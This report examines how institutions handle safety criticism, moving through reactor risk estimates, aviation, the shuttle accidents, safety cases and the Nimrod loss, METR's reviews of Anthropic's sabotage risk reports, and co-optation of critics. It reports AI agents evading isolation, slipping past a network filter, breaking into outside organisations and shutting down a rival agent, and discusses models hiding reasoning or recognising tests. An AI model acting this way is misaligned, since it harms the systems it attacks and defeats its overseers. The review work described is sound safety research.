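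This gives some reason to distrust the newer figure, which comes from the same kind of calculation. On Taebi's estimates, the older figure was too optimistic by a factor of about 28 to 77. If Areva's figure is off by as much, an EPR will suffer core damage once in roughly 21,000 to 58,000 reactor-years. That would still make it 16 times safer than the old fleet, so Areva could have badly underestimated the risk and still be right that its reactor is a great improvement. Nobody knows whether the newer figure is off by as much, because engineers may have learned to calculate better, or they may have missed new mistakes in a new design.

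### Replies to Downer

William Collins (2022) answers Downer in *Is Nuclear Power Safe?*, an essay he wrote in 2015 and later posted on a blog. He concedes that meltdowns have been more than 100 times as frequent as designers claim for new reactors. But he argues that every failed bridge or dam also proves its designers wrong, and that nobody accuses civil engineers of disowning their failures. The United States has recorded 1,645 dam failures since 1848, and a series of dam failures in Henan, China, killed an estimated 230,000 people in 1975. Engineers made improvements and went on building dams. The nuclear industry also investigates and repairs its failures, and Collins thinks it unfair of Downer to treat this as making excuses.

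Collins is right that engineers should investigate and repair, and he finds a weakness in Downer's paper. Downer compared reactors to dams and bridges, and said that public decisions treat the chance of a dam or bridge failing catastrophically as negligible. But dams fail far too often for anyone to treat that chance as negligible.

But Collins mostly defends nuclear power, whereas Downer mostly attacks the calculations. Nuclear power could be worth having even if a reactor melted down every few thousand reactor-years, provided that governments planned for meltdowns. Downer complains that they do not, because they conclude from the calculations that they need not. American law required operators to pool only about $12 billion for accidents, while by November 2013 Japan had set aside roughly $80 billion for the Fukushima cleanup. One can accept Collins's case for building reactors and still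 agree with Downer that the pool is too small.

The historian Edward Constant gave a more general reply, that "most of our stuff works most of the time", whatever philosophers say about the limits of tests. Downer and Ramana accept this for most engineering, where people have good reason to trust engineers because they see bridges stand and cars start. But nobody can watch reactors for long enough to check a rate of one in a million.

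Engineers can also value a risk assessment without believing its estimate of the total risk. The summary of a 2010 meeting between NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission included the saying that all models are wrong but some are useful. An assessment may correctly show that one valve matters more than another, even if it understates the total risk by a factor of fifty. Downer's criticism is strongest when officials rely on the total, for instance to decide that a disaster is too unlikely to prepare for.

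### Why aviation can learn from its failures

Airliners look like a counterexample to this criticism. American regulators require each safety-critical system on an airliner to run for a billion flight-hours, on average, between failures. Testing a single system for that long would take 114,000 years, so engineers test the parts and multiply their failure probabilities, as they do for reactors. The multiplication is doubtful here too, because it assumes that parts fail independently, and two engines can fail together if they hit the same flock of birds. Yet airliners have been about as reliable as the calculations predicted.

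Downer explains this by arguing that regulators don't really depend on the calculations. They judge a new airliner by the record of earlier ones that it closely resembles. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, and thousands of nearly identical aircraft spend most of the day in the air, so rare faults show up. Investigators then trace each fault to its cause. After the loss of two de Havilland Comets in the 1950s, for example, they found that the corners of the rectangular windows concentrated stress in the metal, and later airliners had rounded windows. Such specific lessons remain useful only while new aircraft closely resemble earlier ones.

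The nuclear industry had only about 400 reactors in 2011, of several types and generations, and manufacturers adapted even similar reactors to individual sites. The industry also learns from accidents, but it has fewer failures to learn from, and each lesson applies to fewer plants. Downer's book *Rational Accidents* extends the argument to other technologies that must not fail, such as deep-sea drilling platforms.

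The excellent safety record of ordinary airliners was a poor guide to Concorde, which flew twice as fast and had different wings and alloys. Concorde had no fatal accidents until one crashed near Paris in 2000. But Concordes made only about 50,000 flights in total, and even that many without a crash would have shown only that the crash rate was below about one in 17,000. The bad record of old reactors is likewise an uncertain guide to the EPR.

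The defence that a fault has been fixed is stronger in aviation than in nuclear power. If a manufacturer corrects the fault and airlines then make millions of flights in much the same aircraft, outsiders can see whether the correction worked.

### What NASA fixed after Challenger

In January 1986, on the space shuttle program's 25th mission, the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch and all seven astronauts died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals. Engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching in such cold. The design did not allow for gas damage to the seals, but it had happened on earlier flights and managers had come to accept it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this process the "normalization of deviance".

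The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle as low as one in 100,000 per flight. Some working engineers put it nearer one in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

NASA redesigned the joint and did not fly again for 32 months. It then launched 110 more missions, and the joint destroyed none of them. If the risk had stayed at one in 25, the rate up to and including Challenger, the chance of such a run would have been

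(24/25)^110 ≈ 1%.

This is good evidence that the repair worked.

The commission had also told NASA to set up a safety office with authority of its own, and NASA opened one at its headquarters. In February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of foam insulation from the fuel tank had hit the wing during launch and broken it open. The design did not allow for this either, but foam had come off on most of the flights for which NASA had pictures, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried to get photographs of the damaged area, but managers did not pursue the request.

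The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its August 2003 report that NASA had not fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident. NASA had repaired the booster joint that failed and created the headquarters safety office that the Rogers Commission recommended, but it had not given the office the direct authority over the shuttle programme that the commission called for. Safety staff also depended for their funding on the programmes they were checking.

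Hindsight probably makes the two accidents look more alike than they did at the time. An investigator who knows that foam destroyed a shuttle will easily find warnings about foam, but NASA's managers were also dealing with many other defects that never killed anyone. The finding about the safety office is harder to dismiss as hindsight, because anyone could have asked in 1988 who paid the safety staff and whether they could stop a launch.

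### The AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents working largely on their own broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their ability to hack. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents and published a technical report on the same day as METR's findings. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

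OpenAI accepted that its agents were responsible, which made it hard to argue that nothing had failed. The attack also reached another company's systems, which weakens the defence that the test succeeded because it revealed a dangerous ability. That defence would be sound if the attack had stayed inside a sealed test environment.

A hacking test encourages agents to attack things, so the incident may be less relevant to ordinary use. But METR's finding about the messages matters outside hacking tests, because developers may rely on isolation wherever they run many agents at once. A safeguard that can handle 1,200 separate agents may not handle hundreds that work together, just as Fukushima's backup generators offered little protection when the same wave could reach them all.

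OpenAI rewrote its safety rules and also paused some of its training for two weeks. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. The incident shows that the earlier repairs had not covered every way out, but it does not prove that they had failed, because this was a different gap and apparently a much less harmful one.

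Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. According to Calvin's list, which thezvi reproduces, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". This resembles the defence that people broke the rules, except that Anthropic blamed a badly configured test instead of a careless operator.

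Misconfiguration can explain how the models reached real systems, but not why they attacked them. The configuration error explains most of what happened if a model took everything it could reach to be part of the exercise, but much less if it recognised that it had entered a real company's network and carried on. Anthropic could investigate by repeating the tests in a sealed copy, with clear signs that some targets were real and off limits, to see whether the models stopped.

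Anthropic was right to walk the letter back, since it had inferred the models' goals from a fact about the test. Critics would make the same mistake in reverse if they took the break-ins alone as proof of bad goals. A developer that runs thousands of tests will also misconfigure some of them through human error, so its safety assessment should allow for that.

AI developers share one of aviation's advantages, because people use their models so often that rare faults soon appear. But they replace those models so quickly that a correction to one model's behaviour may not hold for the next. Fixes outside the model, such as network filters and barriers between agents, are easier to keep and check. Engineers can test the same filter against each new model before relying on it.

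## Safety cases and how they handle counter-arguments

Whoever licenses a reactor or approves an AI model has to judge its safety before any accident, mostly from an argument written by the operator or developer. Engineers call this argument a safety case if it is clearly structured, rests on evidence and concludes that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators had to explain why their own platform was safe, not just follow a list of prescribed precautions, and inspectors could examine that argument.

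### Building a case and attacking it

The operator whose backup pumps stand 4 metres above sea level could set out its case like this:

| Part of the case | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The plant can cool its fuel through the worst credible flood | The three sub-claims |
| Sub-claim | The water will rise no higher than 5.5 metres | Flood study |
| Sub-claim | The pump room stays dry in such a flood | Test of the doors and cable seals under 3 metres of water |
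| Sub-claim | The pumps work whenever the room is dry | Monthly test runs |
| Assumption | Staff shut the doors before the water arrives | None yet |

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would weaken or overturn one of these claims. For example, a critic might notice that nobody has tested the room's ventilation duct, which opens to the outside at 5 metres and has a valve to keep water out.

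If engineers test the valve under 3 metres of water and it holds, that evidence removes the doubt. The operator adds the test to the case, and the top claim stands.

The operator may be unable to test the valve until the plant shuts down in spring. It can then accept the objection as a residual doubt and estimate how much it matters. If the sea rises above 5 metres once in 1,000 years, and the valve has a 5% chance of failing, the pumps will flood this way about once in 20,000 years. An inspector can decide whether to accept that risk until spring.

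The operator might instead replace "the pump room stays dry" with "the room's doors and cable seals are watertight". The new claim is true, and the test supports it better than it supported the old one. But water from the duct would still flood the pumps, so the top claim no longer follows. If the operator keeps the top claim, it has absorbed the objection. Narrowing a claim is honest only if the operator also narrows every claim that depends on it. In this case, the top claim would become that the plant can cool its fuel in floods below 5 metres, and the regulator would have to decide whether such a plant may run.

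### Keeping the doubts in the record

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein propose in *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015) that engineers build the whole safety case around doubts, gaining confidence in a claim by listing reasons it might be false and eliminating them one at a time. If the claim is that a room is watertight, a doubt can attack the claim itself (the room flooded last winter), the evidence (the pressure gauge used in the test was faulty) or the inference between them (the seals hold, but the room has other openings). Doubts about an inference are easy to miss because every statement in the case may be true.

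The method shows how many of the listed doubts the engineers have eliminated, for instance three out of four. The count can mislead, because a team that thinks of only one doubt and eliminates it gets a perfect score.

*Assurance 2.0* (Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, 2020) also makes defeaters part of the case. The case's writers search for defeaters, investigate them, and keep the refuted ones on record so that a reviewer need not raise them again. The case is finished only when no remaining doubt is serious enough to change the decision. The writers keep any remaining doubts in the case, with a judgement of how much risk they carry.

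Their approach also values evidence by how well it separates a claim from its opposite. One way to measure this is the ratio

P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false).

Suppose that a watertight room passes the water test 99% of the time and a leaky one passes 10% of the time. A pass is then 9.9 times as likely if the room is watertight, so an engineer who was 50% confident that it was watertight should be 91% confident after a pass. If an inspector only looks at the seals, a watertight room might pass 99% of the time and a leaky one 90%. A pass is then only 1.1 times as likely if the room is watertight, and the engineer's confidence should rise from 50% to only 52%. The operator may record both results as a pass.

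### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was fuel that leaked onto a hot-air duct. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's investigation for the British government, concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

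The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team completed the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave the ministry the impression that it had finished the job, and that neither the ministry's team nor QinetiQ read the manufacturer's reports properly.

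The list included the hot-air duct as hazard H73. The ministry's team later classified it as "tolerable" on what Haddon-Cave considered an inadequate basis. The defeater was therefore on record, but the people responsible closed it with that classification when they needed evidence or a repair.

Haddon-Cave attributed much of this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who are already sure of the conclusion tend to treat an open hazard as unfinished paperwork. The flying record was evidence of safety, but the aircraft had changed over that period. The RAF added air-to-air refuelling in 1982, during the Falklands War, so the earlier years of flying had not tested that change.

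Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having the organisation write more of the content itself, and renaming them "risk cases". The new name might remind writers to look for danger, but a team that believes the aircraft is safe can fill in a risk case just as carelessly as a safety case.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Leveson would have safety engineers try instead to show how the system could cause harm.

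Advocates of safety cases had seen the problem too. Tim Kelly, who developed a common notation for drawing safety cases, described the "apologetic" safety case in *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008). Its writers avoid uncomfortable facts because a redesign would cost too much. One reply to Leveson is that a good safety case already includes the search she wants, since engineers first analyse the hazards and then argue that they have dealt with each one. Advocates also point out that engineers without a written case are just as biased, and that their reasoning is harder for others to inspect. Eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0 go further by requiring the writer to search for counter-arguments.

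These replies work best when someone other than the writer looks for the defeaters. A team listing doubts about its own design will be tempted to choose ones it can remove. An independent reviewer helps, but the Nimrod's adviser was nominally independent and didn't read the reports. Leveson also noted that there was little evidence that safety cases improve safety, and the replies don't provide any.

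Safety work can fail even when everyone reads the evidence fairly. *Probative Blindness* (Rae and colleagues, 2014) describes safety activity that cannot change anyone's belief about whether a system is safe, although it may make people feel more confident. In terms of the ratio above, the activity would produce much the same result whether or not the system was safe. People can also make an informative test useless by deciding beforehand to explain away a bad result.

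A test that confirms what everyone expected may still have been worth doing if it could have come out differently. An easy way to check is to ask the people in charge, before they see the results, what finding would make them delay. The ministry accepted the work on the Nimrod with about 40% of the hazards still open.

### METR and the 2025 pilot

Anthropic's risk reports are among the easiest AI safety cases to follow through their revisions, because METR has published detailed reviews of them. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), argued that the company's models in summer 2025 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by a model that contribute to a later catastrophe. It was practice for possible future duties under Anthropic's safety policy, and was published with an internal review and METR's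 review.

Their case made three general claims: that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. They also examined nine ways sabotage might happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) led to changes in both evidence and wording. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including several about how monitorable the model's written reasoning was. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out while still acting on them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure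 might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, a sensible precaution against rehearsed accounts. It completed only one interview before publishing, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

An earlier draft of the review contained 17 minor and 6 significant objections, and the published version contained 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the later objections were new, so METR had dropped more than 11 of the original 23. METR still thought that Opus 4 might recognise a safety test without writing that it had. Good behaviour during tests would then be weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. This possibility slightly lowered METR's confidence, but it agreed that the risk was very low.

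### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic sent METR a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, received a draft review on 25 February, and sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February version, and a second METR document with the same title (2026) covers the March version.

METR removed two significant and six minor objections in response to the revisions, along with one that private messages had already settled. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had looked mainly at reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as the source of dangerous goals. METR pointed out that such goals could also arise in pretraining or when a model learns from example answers. After the revision, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's usual training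 was relatively unlikely to produce such goals.

The other significant objection was that Anthropic should specify which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in a form that tests could prove wrong. METR withdrew this objection too, but the revision had only partly resolved the underlying problem. In March, METR still complained that the report contained few falsifiable predictions about the long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete.

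Anthropic resolved some of METR's doubts with information that never appeared in the report. It had used an AI system to scan its training environments for incentives to seek power, and it told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. It added that people had checked those environments and found nothing more worrying there than elsewhere. METR then downgraded one objection from significant to minor. Readers have to rely on METR's account of this exchange, as they do for much of what Anthropic told it privately.

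A reply to one concern can also raise another. METR was concerned about how well Opus 4.6 had done at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic explained that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

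Anthropic's conclusion in the 2025 report depended partly on the assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. Anthropic left this assumption out of the Opus 4.6 report, and METR asked for it to be restored in both versions. Omitting an assumption can do more damage than stating a disputed one, because readers are less likely to check whether it still holds.

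METR's main disagreements also remained. It thought Anthropic had relied on tests that a model could recognise as artificial, without investigating how often that happened or how it affected behaviour. It knew of several examples of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR remained "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from such an assessment. Yet it agreed in both reviews that the overall risk was very low but not negligible.

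METR (2026) recommends reading its review of the February version, because that is the report it originally received. A reader who saw only the March review might think Anthropic's first draft was better than it was. Publishing both reviews keeps a record of the doubts that were refuted or repaired, much as Assurance 2.0 requires.

METR did the same with the automated-research section that opened this report. Besides the miscounted survey response, it expected Anthropic to correct a smaller overstatement. The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the tools around the model, but Anthropic had left out "modest".

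| METR's criticism | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Training may have put pressure on the model's written reasoning | 2025 | New evidence from Anthropic's own check, and revised text |
| Redacted comparisons with earlier models needed a public summary | 2025 | Text added on what Anthropic had shared with METR |
| Dangerous goals could arise outside reinforcement learning | February 2026 | Text revised, objection withdrawn |
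| The report should specify the abilities that sabotage requires | February 2026 | Text revised, but METR still wanted more falsifiable predictions |
| The scan for power-seeking incentives needed more explanation | February 2026 | Private evidence, objection reduced to minor |
| The model may recognise tests | 2025 and spring 2026 | Disagreement remained in both Opus 4.6 reviews |
| An assumption about other developers is missing | February and March 2026 | Disagreement remained |
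| The staff survey miscounts a response and omits "modest" | April 2026 | Corrections expected |
| The survey cannot show that a risk is very low | April 2026 | Disagreement remained |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | April 2026 | Disagreement remained |

None of these criticisms changed a headline conclusion, and METR did not ask Anthropic to change one. Anthropic most often changed the text and sometimes changed the evidence it presented. Most objections that required new experiments or another survey remained unresolved, as one would expect over a few weeks even from a cooperative company.

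### Accepting a conclusion without its argument

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion on automated research but criticized the evidence for it. These positions are consistent because a true conclusion can be poorly supported. A reviewer has to judge both whether the model is dangerous and whether the developer has shown that it isn't.

METR also found gaps in the argument beyond the survey. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, but METR noted that progress could still become dangerously fast if people chose the research directions and AI did everything else. Anthropic also treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, without arguing that AI research would be automated first. METR thought this was probably true but wanted evidence.

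METR accepted the conclusion partly because months of public use had produced no alarming reports. How much such silence proves depends on whether anyone would have noticed. Suppose that there was a 10% chance that Opus 4.6 could automate a risky field of research, and that somebody would then have credibly reported it with 90% probability. The silence lowers the chance to about 1%:

0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011.

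The same kind of evidence is weaker when used to rule out sabotage. METR wrote that its confidence in the sabotage conclusion depended partly on weeks of public use without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. The lack of demonstrations suggests that the model's abilities were limited, but a model that was good at hiding sabotage might cause no visible incident for weeks. If sabotage had only a 20% chance of being noticed in that time, the lack of incidents would lower a 10% suspicion of sabotage only to about 8%. Relying on the lack of incidents is close to the mistake people made about the Nimrod, when they took years of flying as proof that it had no rare, hidden fault.

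Evidence from public use also arrives too late for some decisions. Months of use can reassure people about a model, but the company has to decide whether to release it before any of that evidence exists. If a company uses a model only internally, there may never be evidence from public use.

METR gave Anthropic some credit in its verdict for evidence that Anthropic did not present, which weakens Anthropic's incentive to repair the argument. METR limited this problem by explaining that, with the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, asked for much more information, and rated some objections "critical" if the answers had not been good enough. This hypothetical verdict is more useful to a regulator than the actual one, because a regulator normally has to decide whether the applicant has made its case.

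### The autumn reviews

By August, Anthropic had listed METR's concern about models recognising when they are being tested among the ways its report could be wrong. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the company was working on more realistic tests and conceded that its methods for measuring the problem were imperfect. METR had asked for the problem to be investigated, so Anthropic had at least partly accommodated the criticism.

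Anthropic claimed that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour was "very unlikely" to have gone undetected. It supported this with four sub-claims, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the actual training process and the alignment assessment. Two of these were only that such misalignment was "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can together make a strong case, but only if they don't share a weakness. If Anthropic's experience with earlier models comes partly from tests that those models could also recognise, the same defeater weakens two of the four sub-claims.

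thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, charges that the August report concedes versions of his objections at several points and leaves its conclusions unaltered. That would be absorption if the doubts were large enough to matter. A concession is a proper residual doubt if the writer estimates how much risk it adds and the conclusion still holds with that risk included. To prove his charge, thezvi would have to show for each concession that the conclusion needed to change.

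Anthropic did change one conclusion, raising its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026). ITmedia attributes the change to how newer models behaved in tests. In one controlled experiment, Claude Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent. The higher rating applies to different models, so it does not mean that Anthropic had accepted METR's criticism of the Opus 4.6 report.

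In October, METR reviewed the August argument about misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. After hearing from Anthropic, they made small changes to their wording and methodology but did not change any conclusions. Reviewers can be wrong too, and a developer's corrections are part of the same process.

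METR had much better access for its November study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, but the public could follow less of its reasoning. Anthropic had redacted five passages of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, and METR judged that the hidden material had little influence on its conclusions. In the November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain about them.

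Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered the criticism of the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a rebuttal because it directly addresses whether to publish the details, though it would not justify hiding them from a regulator who could keep them confidential. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its safety policy.

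The study was not probatively blind, at least for some of the people who carried it out. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Her claim is stronger than the one in METR's review of the August report, which called an earlier crossing plausible, but the review concerned the models of mid-July and the study covered evidence up to October.

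### A safety case before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Under such a rule, an inadequate case should keep the run paused, even if the reviewer suspects that the model is harmless. By contrast, when METR found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, people were already using Opus 4.6, and the finding didn't require anything to stop.

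The reviewer would also have no evidence from months of public use, because nobody outside the company has used a half-trained model. The developer can test the model only as it is now, and Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that abilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow. A safety case for continued training therefore has to include a forecast of what the model will become.

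METR has repeatedly asked for predictions that evidence could contradict. For example, a developer might state the highest score it expects its model to get on a set of hacking tasks at the next checkpoint, and agree to stop if the model scores higher. Reviewers could then see whether the developer understands its model well enough to continue.

The arrangement would still be vulnerable to the pressures behind the Nimrod safety case. A paused training run leaves expensive computers idle, so the people writing the safety case may regard it as the last document they need to restart the run. OpenAI's proposal would change little if those people could also list the defeaters and decide which are tolerable. Rules on who must answer a reviewer's objections, and who may refuse permission, would matter as much as the safety case itself.

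## Co-optation: bringing critics inside

An institution can also respond to its critics by giving them a place inside it, such as a seat on an advisory board or a post on a research team. This is called co-optation when the institution does it to avert a threat to itself. The sociologist Philip Selznick gave the term this meaning in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority.

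### Who changed whom in the Tennessee Valley

Congress created the Authority in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and improve farming in a poor region across seven southern states. Private power companies fought it, and a federal agency that flooded farmland could not count on local support. The Authority's directors promised to work through the valley's existing institutions, a policy they called "grass roots" democracy. Selznick did fieldwork there in 1942 and 1943 and found that the phrase covered two different arrangements.

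In formal co-optation, an organisation gives outsiders the appearance and burdens of authority but little of the power. The Tennessee Valley Authority, for example, relied on local farmers' associations to help run its fertiliser demonstrations. The members did some of the work and shared public responsibility for it, but on Selznick's account they had little say over policy.

In informal co-optation, an organisation gives real influence to people who already hold power, usually without announcing it. The Authority left most of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges and their advisers, who were allied with the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers. Harcourt Morgan, one of the first three directors, had been president of the University of Tennessee and represented the same interests on the board.

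In return, the Authority got political support for its electricity programme, which mattered more to its survival. But its own policies changed. It had planned to keep a wide strip of land around its reservoirs in public ownership, but bought much less after its agricultural staff objected. It also sided with the colleges against other federal agencies, including the Farm Security Administration, which helped poor tenant farmers. Black farmers got little from the programme.

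The farm leaders whom the Authority brought in changed it at least as much as it changed them. To tell which side changed the other in such a case, one has to compare what each wanted beforehand with what happened. The land policy is Selznick's best evidence because the Authority reversed its original plan.

His account of the motive is less well supported. Morgan was a director from the start, so the farm interests had helped to build the Authority and were not outside critics whom an established agency had to pacify. The Authority might also have achieved less for poor farmers if it had fought the colleges and lost.

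### Five questions about an insider

Consultation, partnership and hiring for expertise can all look like co-optation. If the operator of the power plant on the estuary invites the critic of its backup pumps to a meeting and listens to her, that is consultation, because she never joins the organisation. In a partnership, she and the operator would both contribute to a flood study, and neither could change its terms alone. The operator would be hiring for expertise if it needed a flood engineer and chose her because she is a good one.

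One can judge how much independence a critic would keep inside an institution by asking who selects and pays her, who sets the agenda, whether she can publish, and who can end the arrangement.

Selection can bias a review even if everybody is honest. Suppose five engineers put the chance of the pumps flooding in the next century at 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6%. If the operator knows their views and picks the engineer who said 2%, the public will read an independent estimate that is half the average of the five.

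The right to publish matters for a similar reason. If an operator commissions ten reviews and withholds the three unfavourable ones, readers will see only the seven favourable ones. An operator that sets the agenda can ask the critic about evacuation leaflets and never about pumps. She may also censor herself if the operator pays her or can dismiss her at will. But a critic who can resign and explain why has some power, because a public resignation may make the operator look worse than the original criticism would.

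The answers show how much power the insider has, but not why the institution brought her in. Selznick's definition of co-optation includes the purpose of averting a threat, so anyone who alleges it also needs evidence of purpose, as does anyone who calls absorption deliberate. A company may want both to learn from a critic and to quieten her.

### Three studies after Selznick

In *Desperately Seeking Selznick* (2004), Laurence O'Toole and Kenneth Meier looked for signs of co-optation in data on some 500 Texas school districts. They measured how often superintendents dealt with outsiders such as business leaders and state legislators. More contact was associated with better school results, but mainly for pupils who were already better off. One would expect this if managers who build outside support end up serving the people with the most power. The evidence is indirect because O'Toole and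 Meier measured contacts and results, and did not observe anyone bringing a critic inside.

In *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (2005), Patrick Coy and Timothy Hedeen traced the co-optation of community mediation in the United States, in which trained volunteers help neighbours settle disputes. Many of the people who started it in the 1970s wanted an alternative to the courts.

Coy and Hedeen divide what followed into four stages. First, the movement and the authorities begin to deal with each other. The authorities then take over the movement's language and methods, and later its leaders and programmes. In the last stage, the movement changes. Many mediation centres came to depend on the courts for cases and money, so the alternative to the courts became one of their services. More people probably got mediation as a result, which some of the founders would have counted as a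 success.

The stages suggest what to watch for, since an institution can adopt a movement's vocabulary long before anyone's goals change. But Coy and Hedeen based the stages on a case where co-optation was completed, so we can't tell from them how often the process stops partway.

Co-optation can also fail outright. In *Toxic Waste Siting and Community Resistance* (1996), David Murphree, Stuart Wright and Helen Rose Ebaugh studied a company's attempt to co-opt local opponents of a toxic-waste site. They divide such attempts into three parts: channelling opponents into a manageable procedure, including them in it, and controlling how important the issue seems. The residents' opposition survived the attempt. Critics who accept an invitation have therefore not necessarily given in, and residents who keep their own organisation outside the talks can return to it if the talks achieve nothing.

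### Ethics boards, partnerships and corporate researchers

AI companies began bringing in critics on a large scale in the late 2010s. On 26 March 2019, Google announced an outside council on AI ethics, with eight members and four meetings planned for that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google, which had chosen the members, dissolved the council on 4 April before it did any work, so nobody can say whether it would have changed Google or only improved the company's image.

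Large technology companies, including Google, Facebook and Microsoft, founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and civil-society groups joined later. Access Now, which campaigns for digital rights, left in October 2020. It said it had not found that the Partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes, and that the role of groups like itself was shrinking. This was one member's judgement, and other groups stayed. But Access Now's complaint fits formal co-optation well, since it had a seat but, by its own account, hardly any influence, though it could still leave and say why.

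An employee has less freedom than an outsider to publish criticism. Timnit Gebru, already known for research on racial and gender bias in face-analysis software, was co-leading Google's ethical AI team in 2020 when she and several co-authors wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She set conditions for complying and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would discuss a leaving date. In December, Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but she says it fired her.

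Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant work, including work on making models use less energy. Readers could check this criticism against the paper. But academic authors usually just add missing references, so this criticism explains a request for revisions better than a demand for withdrawal. The paper passed peer review and appeared in March 2021 at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

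Google had chosen Gebru, paid her, controlled publication under its name and could end her employment. It may not have hired her to neutralise a critic, since a company building language models also has ordinary reasons to want her expertise. But the case shows what happened when her findings conflicted with its wishes. If Google was trying to contain criticism, it failed, because the dispute made the paper famous.

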